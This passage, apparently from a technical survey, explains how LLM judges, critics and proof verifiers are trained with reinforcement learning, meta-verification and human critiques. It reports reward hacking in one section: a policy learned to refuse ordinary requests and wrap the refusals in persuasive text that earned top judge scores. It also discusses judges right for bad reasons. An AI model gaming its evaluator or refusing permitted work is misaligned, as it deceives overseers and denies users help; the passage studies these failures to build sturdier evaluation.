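A Self-Taught judge learns only from judgments with the right verdict. Reinforcement learning can also make judgments with the wrong verdict less likely. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used it to train judges from Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The training data was 22,000 pairs of answers, 17,000 made from WildChat requests in the way just described and 5,000 from math problems with known solutions. In each math pair, the worse answer reached the wrong result.

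The reward is 1 if the judge picks the better answer and 0 if it doesn't. J1 uses an algorithm called GRPO.

1. The judge writes a group of judgments of the same pair.
2. A program compares each verdict with the label and assigns the rewards.
3. The algorithm calculates how far each reward is above or below the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

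4. It makes every token in a judgment more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If six of eight judgments are right, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right judgment has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the pair has no effect on training. Pairs are therefore most useful when the judge sometimes gets them right, as with the bugs that CriticGPT's contractors planted.

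The reward depended only on the verdict, but the prompt asked the judges to set out criteria, compare the answers and, where helpful, write a reference answer. The trained judges did these things and also rechecked whether an answer was correct. Because the prompt asked for most of these steps, they are only weak evidence that rewarding the verdict changes how judges reason.

#### Position bias

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on both orders of every pair of answers to reduce position bias. They also tried a stricter reward, given only if the judge picked the better answer in both orders. A judge that always chose the first answer would get the ordinary reward half the time but never the stricter one.

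On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answers to questions with checkable solutions, the smaller judge trained with the ordinary reward changed its verdict on 36.8% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. The stricter reward lowered this to 28.7% and raised the share of pairs the judge got right in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%.

Scoring each answer separately worked better still. The judge reads one answer at a time, gives it a score from 0 to 10, and earns the reward if the better answer gets the higher score. The developers therefore only needed to know which answer was better, not what score each deserved. Because the judge sees the answers separately, their order can't affect the result, but 9.4% of pairs ended in a tie. The smaller judge ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly.

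#### What the training improved

The table compares the main J1 judges with the Llama models they started from. For the two benchmarks marked "both orders", a verdict counts as correct only if the judge picks the better answer whichever comes first. Random guessing would score about 25% on those and 50% on the others.

| Accuracy | Llama 8B | J1 8B | Llama 70B | J1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 69.5% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 93.3% |
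| RM-Bench | 54.0% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 82.7% |
| PPE Correctness | 54.7% | 59.2% | 65.7% | 72.9% |
| JudgeBench (both orders) | 32.3% | 42.0% | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| FollowBenchEval (both orders) | 30.2% | 48.3% | 52.2% | 69.3% |
| PPE Preference | 56.4% | 60.3% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

The larger judge improved by at least seven percentage points on every benchmark except PPE Preference, where it gained 0.4. That benchmark consists of about 10,200 choices people made between chatbots' answers. People often disagree about such choices, which limits how well any judge can do, and even DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, reached only 68.0%. Still, Self-Taught Evaluators showed the same pattern on MT-Bench. Training on constructed labels made strong models better at finding mistakes and instructions that an answer ignored, but hardly better at predicting what people prefer.

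Comparing J1 with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge, helps separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the data, because EvalPlanner was trained on the same 22,000 pairs but with two rounds of DPO. Averaged over the two PPE benchmarks, J1 scored 59.8% against EvalPlanner's 54.1% at the smaller size, and 69.6% against 67.9% at the larger. EvalPlanner scored slightly higher on RewardBench at the larger size, so the choice of algorithm seems to matter more for weaker models.

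Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. When Whitehouse and colleagues gave wrong verdicts a reward of −1 instead of 0, the smaller judge's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on FollowBenchEval and rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench. In standard GRPO, this change should make almost no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages either way. The two benchmarks have only 205 and 350 pairs, and the results probably reflect variation between training runs.

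### Rewarding a critique for the revision that follows it

A verdict can be right or wrong, but a critique has no label to compare it with. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, instead rewarded a critique according to how often it led to a better answer. They call this its *critique utility* and estimate it as

utility of a critique = (1/M) × Σ PS(revision, original answer)

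M is the number of revisions a model writes after reading the critique. The preference score PS is 1 if a judge prefers the revision to the original answer, 0.5 if it considers them equally good, and 0 if it prefers the original.

In their experiments, the critic wrote four critiques of each answer, and the model that had written the answer produced five revisions for each critique. Another model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, compared every revision with the original in both orders. A critique's utility was the average of these ten comparisons. If seven favored the revision, two were ties and one favored the original, the utility would be 0.8. With 8,000 answers, training one critic took 320,000 comparisons. No one rated the critiques, but the method still depended on a model's comparisons of the answers.

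The training rule has the same goal as DPO. However, DPO uses only the information that one output is better than another, while this rule also uses the size of the difference. For each critique, training moves the critic toward

log(new probability / old probability) = utility/β − log Z

where β again sets the penalty for drifting and Z is the average of exp(utility/β) over the four critiques. The loss is the squared difference between the two sides. Suppose β is 1 and the four utilities are 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The targets on the right-hand side are then 0.36, −0.04, −0.04 and −0.44, so the best critique should become about 1.4 times as likely as before and the worst about 0.6 times as likely.

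Adding the same amount to all four utilities would not change these targets, so only the differences between critiques of the same answer affect the training. This is useful because models can often improve an answer without any critique. When the answering models simply revised their own work, the revisions scored an average of 72.6% against the originals, with ties counting as half.

#### Compared with training on rated critiques

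Yu and colleagues also trained critics on ratings. They had the same Qwen model compare critiques directly, then used DPO on its choices. The table shows the results for a critic based on Llama-3-8B. GPT-4 compared the answers for the first row. The next three rows give the share of problems solved after revision.

| | Before training | Trained on rated critiques | Trained on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
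| Critique utility | 75.8% | 72.9% | 84.3% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 58.1% | 60.8% | 71.0% |
| MATH (harder math) | 25.4% | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| MBPP (programming) | 39.3% | 39.0% | 41.1% |
| RewardBench | 69.7% | 65.6% | 77.6% |

The math and programming results are the most convincing because they are based on known answers and test programs instead of a model's preference. Training on revisions also gave the highest utility for each of the four other critics tested.

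The comparison was uneven, because the revision-based method used forty comparisons for every answer while the ratings covered only two pairs of critiques. However, the revision-based method still did better when the developers reduced it to two critiques with one revision each. A more important limitation is that a model rated the critiques unaided, whereas CriticGPT's raters were people who knew about a planted bug. The experiment is good evidence that an unaided model's ratings can make a poor reward, but it does not show that informed human ratings would.

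A small human evaluation suggests why the ratings worked badly. On 200 answers, people preferred the revision-trained critic's critique 38% of the time and the rating-trained critic's 29.5% of the time, and the rest were ties. That difference could be due to chance. But they also preferred the revisions based on the revision-trained critic's critiques, by 47.5% to 27%, which is hard to explain by chance. Yu and colleagues found that the rating-trained critic tended to write rich, thorough critiques with vague suggestions and sometimes reported faults that didn't exist. A rater may like such a critique even though it gives the reviser little to act on.

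#### What a better revision can hide

An inaccurate critique can also lead to a good revision. In the example from the first section, critique A correctly explained that `remove_negatives` skips items, but falsely claimed that it crashes on an empty list. A model that revised the function would probably fix the loop and add a needless check for empty lists. The new function would work, so critique A would earn as much as a critique without the false claim. A person reading critique A would still waste time on the imaginary crash. Conversely, an accurate critique earns nothing if the reviser can't fix the problem.

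A critic might also learn to write out the solution for the reviser to copy. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* prompts the critic not to give direct solutions, which should make this less likely.

*Critique-RL* (2025) reports that critics rewarded only through revisions can become too conservative and encourage the other model to leave its answers alone. This is safe when many answers are already correct, because a bad suggestion might spoil them. Some developers therefore combine two kinds of reward, as in *RefCritic* (2025), where the critic is rewarded both for judging a solution correctly and for giving feedback that improves it. *ProCrit* (2026), which detects sarcasm in posts with images, rewards the critic's feedback only if the revision is verifiably better, and treats feedback that makes no difference as neutral.

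### What policies learn from such judges

A benchmark shows how a judge rates a fixed set of answers. Training a policy against the judge generates new answers and reinforces those that score well, so it can expose weaknesses that no benchmark covers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, point out that earlier work on reasoning judges, including J1, did not systematically study what happens when a policy trains against them.

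They treated one strong model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as a gold standard. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others first imitated the gold judge's written reasoning and then trained with GRPO on the reward

1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

so a score that was three points off earned about 0.89. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training three small policies, and the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. A policy that was really improving by the gold judge's standard would score higher with both judges. One that was exploiting the smaller judge's mistakes would score higher only with that judge.

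Agreement in the table is a statistic for which 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' final scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's scoring guidelines | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
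| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | High |

Nearly all the policies eventually earned close to the maximum score from the judge they trained with. When that judge didn't reason, the policy's score from the gold judge rose for a while and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and a penalty for drifting from the original policy didn't prevent it either. When the training judge had imitated the gold judge's reasoning, the policy's gold score kept rising.

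Although the two 4B reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally well, only the one that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning produced policies that the gold judge rated highly. The judges trained with reinforcement learning alone most resemble J1, although J1 learned from constructed labels instead of another model's judgments.

#### High scores for useless answers

The high scores did not reflect good answers. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and trained with the 4B reasoning judge. The policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusal with text that persuaded judges to approve of it, and it did this consistently across those outputs. When a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the policy wrote no essay, and the gold judge gave it 9 out of 9. The researchers rewrote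 the gold judge's instructions several times to cover such answers, but it still failed to detect them.

The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. GPT-4.1 is a judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark used to test Meta-Rewarding. On the benchmark's creative writing prompts, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The two Qwen-based policies did not do as well on these prompts. With a judge that compared answers in pairs, a Llama policy learned a similar strategy and reached 90.8%.

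At least one policy therefore learned to get high scores from its judge while becoming much less useful. Judges that imitated the gold judge's reasoning probably picked up its weaknesses too, so an answer that exploited them also got a high score from the gold judge. The other judges had different weaknesses, and the gold judge could detect when a policy exploited them. Policies may have exploited both groups of judges, even though the gold judge could detect it in only one. The study shows that reasoning judges can imitate another judge more closely, but it doesn't show that they lead to better answers.

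Liu and colleagues recommend against relying on a single judge or benchmark. They suggest combining several judges and training them on the deceptive answers that policies learn to produce. Checking some answers without relying on a model's judgment, for example by running tests on code, would also help reveal mistakes that all the judges share.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A more basic weakness of verdict rewards is that random guessing gets a two-way verdict right half the time. A judge can also be right for a bad reason. Suppose it compares `remove_negatives` with a correct one-line version. If it prefers the correct version because "it is shorter", it earns the same reward as if it had found the bug.

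In a simple model, a judge works out the better of two answers in some cases and guesses in the rest, so it makes about as many lucky guesses as errors. At 75% accuracy, one in three of its right verdicts would be a lucky guess. The share would be two in three at 60% accuracy and one in nine at 90%. Math problems have far more possible answers, so a guess rarely succeeds and a right answer is better evidence of sound reasoning.

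Keeping only the judgments that reach the correct verdict does little to remove lucky guesses. If a judge guessed 15 times on each pair, it would be right at least once on all but about one pair in 33,000. The Self-Taught Evaluators method would keep a judgment that guessed correctly and train the next judge to imitate its reasoning.

Shortcuts that work more often than not are a worse problem than pure guessing. Guesses earn an average reward of 0.5 and sound reasoning earns more, so reinforcement learning should still favor sound reasoning, though more slowly. But if the better answer is also the longer one in 70% of the training pairs, a judge that always chooses the longer answer earns an average of 0.7, which is more than it would earn from careful analysis that was right 65% of the time.

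#### How often it happens

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tried to measure how often judges reach correct verdicts for bad reasons. They used HelpSteer3, a data set in which people chose between two answers and explained their choice, and checked whether a judge's main points matched the human explanation. When the verdict was correct, the critique was still flawed by this test 26.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter judge from the RM-R1 family. On math problems, correct answers with invalid solutions were extremely rare.

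The exact figures are uncertain. A model did the matching, and the researchers checked this method on only 49 examples, where it was right about 92% of the time. The method would also count a judge as flawed for giving a good reason the person hadn't mentioned. But *R-Align* (2026) reports similar or higher rates with a different checker. On three benchmarks, between 37% and 62% of the correct verdicts from a 32-billion-parameter judge called RRM-32B had unsound justifications, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B, a smaller general model. *R-Align* suggests that policies can exploit the unreliable cues behind such verdicts, which could help explain why RLHF with some judges is unstable.

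One remedy is to rate the critique itself. DeepSeek used experts' ratings for DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for mathematical proofs, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes a judge trained with a small set of human critiques. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares judgments that reach the same correct verdict and trains the judge to prefer the better-justified ones. In *RightDiff* (2026), part of the reward depends on whether the judge identifies the important differences between the answers.

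#### Using the reasons people give

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the sentence or two that people often write to explain why they chose one answer over another. An outcome reward uses only the choice. It also adjusts every token of a judgment in the same direction, so training treats a judge that chose the wrong criterion the same as one that applied the right criterion badly.

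In this method, the judge first writes a judgment without seeing the human explanation. The same model then reads the explanation and recomputes its next-token probabilities at each point in that judgment. Training moves the judge's original probabilities toward the new ones. If the person complained that an answer was hard to read, for example, the judge would become more likely to name readability as a criterion.

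Hong and colleagues got better results when they copied the changes at only some tokens, leaving out the 70% where the explanation had most increased the model's certainty. They think training on those tokens pushes the judge to memorize one way of phrasing a criterion, while training on the others preserves a wider range. Judges trained with this filter did name more varied criteria.

A 30-billion-parameter model trained with the method was more accurate than one trained on the same data with outcome-based reinforcement learning, both on chat questions (80.5% against 74.1%) and at recognizing factual answers (79.2% against 71.8%). On math, the two methods tied on one benchmark, and outcome rewards led on the other, 87.4% to 84.2%. This fits the idea that rewarding the verdict works well when correctness is clearly what matters, but that it gives little guidance when the judge also has to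 decide what to look for. The average over both benchmarks rose from 80.3% to 82.5% with the method. Without the filter it was 80.2%, so the explanations alone did not raise the overall result at this size.

Hong and colleagues also had each judge choose the best of eight pieces of creative writing by comparing them in pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 preferred the chosen piece to a reference answer 63.2% of the time when the judge had learned from explanations and 55.6% of the time when it had been trained on verdicts. The researchers did not train a policy with either judge because of the cost. The eight pieces came from a model that had not been trained to score well with the judge, so the test can't show whether learning from explanations makes a judge harder to deceive.

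## DeepSeekMath-V2, where experts' ratings trained a model to replace them

In November 2025, DeepSeek released a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs in ordinary language (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). It learned from experts' ratings of its reasons as well as its verdicts. Experts first scored proofs, then scored a verifier's analyses of proofs. Models trained on those scores eventually labeled new proofs without the experts.

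Proofs need this kind of checking because a right final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, and many proof problems have no numerical answer. Shao and colleagues found that models trained on final answers often marked proofs as valid despite obvious flaws.

### Experts score the proofs

The developers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematical experts scored a random sample of the proofs.

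- **1:** the proof is complete and justifies every step.
- **0.5:** the overall logic is sound, but the proof has minor errors or leaves out details.
- **0:** the proof has a fatal error or a severe gap.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis that describes any faults, and gives a score on the same scale. In the first stage, the developers trained it with GRPO, the algorithm used for J1, on the reward

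format × score

The format factor is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. The score factor is 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|, so a score that is off by half a point gets 0.5. This is an outcome reward, so invented faults don't lower the verifier's reward as long as its score is right.

### Experts score the analyses

To close this loophole, experts also scored the verifier's analyses. An analysis gets 0 if all the faults it reports are invented. It gets 0.5 if only some are invented, or if all are real but it describes something inaccurately or gives the proof a score that doesn't fit the faults. Otherwise it gets 1.

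DeepSeek trained a *meta-verifier* to predict these scores from the problem, the proof and the analysis. The meta-verifier's score then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

format × score × meta

Suppose the task is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, and a proof checks only that 1, 2 and 3 give 2, 6 and 12. An expert scores this proof 0. The table shows what five invented analyses of it would earn if each has the right format and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

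| Analysis | Score it gives the proof | Score factor | Meta factor | Reward without meta | Reward with meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The proof checks only three cases." | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "For n = 3 the result is 10, not 12." | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Makes both of these claims | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Checking only three cases is a minor gap." | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "The proof is correct." | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

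The second analysis has the right score for an invented reason. It earns 1 without the third factor and 0 with it.

The last analysis gets a meta score of 1 because the meta-verifier's instructions are to accept any analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. The score factor catches the mistake here, but a verifier that described only one of a proof's two fatal errors could still earn the full reward.

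#### The measured improvement

With the third factor, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training, while its scores for the proofs stayed equally accurate. However, the same meta-verifier supplied the training reward and measured the quality of the analyses, so training should raise the measured quality even if the verifier partly learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier mistakenly accepts.

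The verifier could also have improved its average by reporting only its safest complaint about each proof. The unchanged accuracy makes it unlikely that it stopped looking for faults, but doesn't show whether its analyses became less complete. Experts could have settled both questions by scoring a sample of analyses from before and after this training, without knowing which was which. Shao and colleagues report no such comparison.

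The final verifier trained on both sets of expert scores, so it can rate analyses as well as write them. Meta-Rewarding also used one model for both jobs, but its meta-judge had no examples of good ratings to learn from.

*OmniVerifier-M1 (2026)* adapts the meta-verification reward to an image verifier. It reports substantially better results when the verifier marks a fault with a box instead of describing it in words and when training keeps the rewards for the verdict and the rationale separate.

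### Labeling new proofs without experts

The verifier supplied the reward for training a proof generator. As the generator improved, its errors became subtler, and experts took longer to label the new proofs that the verifier needed to learn from. DeepSeek first helped the experts by giving them several machine-written analyses of each proof. The developers then realized that the meta-verifier could check the faults listed in those analyses, so they automated the rest of the labeling.

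1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. If an analysis reports faults, the model checks it m times. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of these checks confirm its findings.
3. A program finds the lowest score that any analysis gave the proof. If at least k analyses with that score are valid, the score becomes the proof's label.
4. If the checks confirm no faults in any analysis, the label is 1.
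5. In all other cases, the developers discard the proof or send it to experts.

The examples below apply the rules to four invented proofs with n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2. With these values, an analysis is valid if at least three of its five checks confirm it.

| Proof | Scores in the eight analyses | Result of the checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Five 1s, three 0s | Two of the 0s are valid | Label 0 |
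| Second | Six 1s, two 0.5s | Neither 0.5 is valid | Label 1 |
| Third | Seven 1s, one 0 | The 0 is valid | Discard or ask experts |
| Fourth | Four 1s, three 0.5s, one 0 | The 0.5s are valid, but the 0 is not | Discard or ask experts |

The third proof probably has a fatal error, but only one valid analysis found it. Three valid analyses of the fourth agree on a score of 0.5, but the published rule counts only the lowest score, so one mistaken 0 keeps the proof out of the training set. The rule excludes some usable proofs to avoid doubtful labels.

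A larger n makes it less likely that a flawed proof gets a label of 1. Suppose each analysis has a 20% chance of finding a fatal error, the checks always confirm real errors, and there are no false alarms. With eight analyses, the proof has about a 50% chance of getting the correct label of 0, a 34% chance of getting no label, and a 17% chance of getting a 1. With sixteen analyses, the chances are about 86%, 11% and 3%.

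That calculation assumes that the analyses are independent. As with the repeated judgments in Meta-Rewarding, a larger n won't reveal an error that the verifier misses every time, and the proof will receive a score of 1.

#### What the paper leaves out

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labeling replaced human annotation entirely. The experts still influenced the labels, because the model had learned to judge proofs and analyses from their earlier scores. Shao and colleagues write that in quality checks the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but they give no agreement rate or sample size.

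DeepSeekMath-V2 also doesn't report how many proofs or analyses the experts scored, or the values of n, m and k. We therefore can't tell how much expert work it took to replace the experts, or how many wrong labels the verifier learned from. Both numbers would matter to anyone using the method in a field where experts are scarce.

### The contest results

DeepSeek trained the generator to write a proof followed by an analysis of it. The reward was

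0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-analysis score

The verifier scored the proof. The self-analysis score was the accuracy of the generator's own score multiplied by a meta-verification score. A generator that wrote a worthless proof and correctly explained its faults would earn 0.24, while one that rated the same proof correct would earn nothing. Before this training, the generator tended to rate its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

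For the hardest contest problems, the developers added a large search. The model began with 64 proofs of each problem and wrote 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 in all. It then used the analyses to revise the highest-scoring proofs, giving priority to analyses that reported faults. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. Experts graded the highest-scoring proof.

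| Contest | Problems fully solved | Points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 11 of 12 | 118 of 120 |

The first two results reached gold-medal level, and the highest human score on that Putnam was 90. Because experts graded them, these results are better evidence of proof-writing ability than the paper's tests on 91 other problems, which DeepSeek's own verifier graded.

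These results are only indirect evidence that meta-verification helps. The starting model, the generator's training and the search could all have contributed, and DeepSeek did not train a comparable system without meta-verification. A verifier that often invented reasons might still have been useful for choosing among thousands of proofs if its scores were accurate.

Shao and colleagues also report more direct evidence about the verifier. The model's proofs passed all 64 checks on the problems it fully solved, and on the others it typically identified the real faults in its proofs. This is encouraging, but the second finding rests on only four problems across the three contests.

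### Testing verifiers against errors marked by experts

In 2026, researchers tested whether general models could find errors that experts had marked in proofs. None of the benchmarks below tested DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier, but they show how difficult its task is and how much a test can miss if it checks only scores.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, collected 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Experts with PhD-level training marked the first fatal error in each proof and any smaller, repairable errors before it. They read past the first small error because it might not be what made the proof fail.

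Each model had to decide whether a proof was valid and explain why. The researchers had another model, gpt-oss-120b, compare the explanation with the experts' notes. The summary score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the scores on valid and invalid proofs, so a model can't do well by accepting or rejecting everything.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, reasons included |
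|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 | 47.9 |

Even the last column is fairly generous. A model that rejected an invalid proof but missed the fatal error could still get half credit.

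The results also show how much a meta-evaluator can gain from an expert's notes. As a verifier, gpt-oss-120b rejected only 38.7% of the invalid proofs. Given the experts' notes and asked only to rate other models' explanations, it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. The notes served the same purpose as the bug descriptions given to CriticGPT's raters. DeepSeek's meta-verifier learned from expert scores, but it had no notes on the new proofs it helped label.

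A model that wrote sound proofs wasn't necessarily good at checking them either. GPT-5.5 made relatively few reasoning errors in its own proofs, but 74 of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted had such errors. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it was too strict about conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation.

#### A direct comparison of the two rewards

Kong and colleagues also ran a comparison that the DeepSeek paper lacks. They trained one version of a 35-billion-parameter verifier only on whether its verdict was right, and another on how well its verdict and reasons matched the experts' notes. They tested both on 94 held-out proofs, scoring only the verdicts.

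| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Rewarded for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Rewarded for the verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |

Rewarding the reasons seems to have improved the verdicts too, but the evidence is weak. The 4.8-point difference in rejecting invalid proofs amounts to fewer than five proofs. The experiment also tested a reward based on expert notes for each training proof, and that reward is more reliable than DeepSeek's learned meta-verifier.

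Changes to the training data had a larger effect. Adding more expert-annotated proofs made the verifier reject too often, because most of those proofs were flawed. The researchers then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections and added about 1,200 repaired proofs as valid examples. This raised balanced F1 from 66.4 to 79.1. Accepting a proof only if it passed all eight separate checks raised the score to 82.1.

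#### Errors in research mathematics

Research papers are a harder test because they are long and few people can check them. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later reported a total of 109 errors in them. GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of these errors, even after eight attempts per paper. It also reported several other errors per paper, some of which may have been real, since the authors might not have found or mentioned every mistake.

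A smaller test avoided much of that uncertainty. Expert referees had reviewed proofs that AI systems wrote for problems from mathematicians' own research. Barkallah and colleagues kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed. Three were correct, and the other 13 contained 24 separate errors. A verifier had to identify where each error was and explain what was wrong. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors, and 76% of the errors it reported matched one the referees had found.

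The researchers also tried having a model rewrite each proof as short blocks and then check them one at a time. Each block stated its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. This helps expose steps that assume more than earlier steps proved. In one olympiad proof, an early result established that a set could not contain both d and −d. The verifier caught a later step that used this result as if all nonzero members of the set had the same sign.

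In a single run, this method found 66% of the referees' 24 errors, and 77% of its reports matched those errors. The improvement is only about three errors. Further runs raised the share found to 71% but barely helped the ordinary method. Repeating the same check, as DeepSeek's labeling process does, may therefore leave many errors undiscovered.

### Why repeated checks can miss the same error

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) examines how verifiers miss errors. Sometimes a model repeated the flawed step in its own analysis and approved it. At other times, it supplied a missing argument itself and treated the proof as complete.

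They tested six models on three sets of olympiad-level proofs that people had graded. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on incorrect ones, ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%. The data sets don't include marked errors, so the test can't show whether a model rejected a proof for the right reason.

To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5 Mini mark errors in 140 flawed proofs with the help of reference solutions, and checked 15 of its annotations themselves. They then searched for prompts that would help gpt-oss-120b find these errors. With the strictest single prompt, the model found 108 of the 140, and with twelve different prompts combined, it found all but three. One prompt used the model's tendency to fill gaps by telling it to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. The model also rejected many correct proofs with these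 prompts, so the researchers later built a voting system with fewer false alarms. Varying the prompt may be a better way to catch errors than repeating the same one.

NVIDIA's entry in IMO 2026 used a search similar to DeepSeek's. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, whose training data included 52,016 examples of meta-verification. The team largely followed DeepSeek's rewards for training the generator but dropped the part for self-analysis. The official graders gave the system 30 of 42 points, one above the cutoff for gold.

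The system's own verifiers had estimated about 32 points, and a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 estimated roughly the same. The entire difference from the official score came from two proofs that the official graders gave one point each. Two points is a small error, but models from different companies all made it, which Moshkov and colleagues attribute to a "shared blind spot".

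They also used 300 proofs from a development run to test rules for accepting proofs, treating the jury's grades as the correct answers. The rules in the first two rows each use one version of NVIDIA's model, and those in the last two combine two specially trained versions.

| Rule | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General version, 8 of 8 checks approve | 31.6% | 22.8% |
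| Version fine-tuned on proofs, 8 of 8 approve | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Two trained versions, 16 of 16 approve | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Two trained versions, 14 of 16 approve | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The strictest rule accepted few incorrect proofs but rejected four out of five correct ones. That is reasonable in a search, because the system can keep working on a rejected proof, whereas accepting a wrong one ends the search. The rule would be a poor way to label training data if every rejected proof counted as incorrect, but DeepSeek's process leaves doubtful proofs unlabeled.

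Of the 25 proofs that passed all 16 checks, the jury gave 23 full marks, one 6 out of 7, and one 0. The proof that scored 0 relied on an invalid claim about symmetry, and an explicit counterexample disproved its conclusion. All three versions of NVIDIA's model had approved it in all eight of their checks. DeepSeek's rules would label such a proof 1, because no analysis reported a fault for the meta-verifier to check. The true error rate may be higher than the one in the table, because the jury, whose grades were treated as correct, had overrated the same two IMO proofs as NVIDIA's verifiers.

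## Training general judges from a small set of human critiques

A mathematician can usually settle whether a fault reported in a proof is real, so experts' scores gave DeepSeek's verifier a firm standard. Nobody can check an advertisement or a message of sympathy this way. Developers often train judges for such open-ended tasks on pairs of answers labeled with the one people preferred, but rewarding only the outcome also reinforces right choices made for bad reasons. In 2026, several research groups started comparing a judge's reasons with reasons people had written. A human critique gives the meta-evaluator something to check against, as the bug descriptions did for CriticGPT's raters, although it is an opinion and not a known fact.

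### The human critiques in HelpSteer3

Most of these critiques come from one NVIDIA data set, which later papers usually call HelpSteer3. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 40,476 comparisons of two answers to the same prompt. The prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and 17 models wrote the answers. Three to five annotators compared each pair independently. They chose the better answer, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. They could search the internet but not use language models.

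| Subset | Comparisons | Extra requirement for annotators |
|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | None |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 4,918 | Degree in a relevant subject |

More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. *HelpSteer3* (2025) presents a companion data set from a similar number of people, in which some annotators wrote feedback on answers and others used the feedback to edit the answers.

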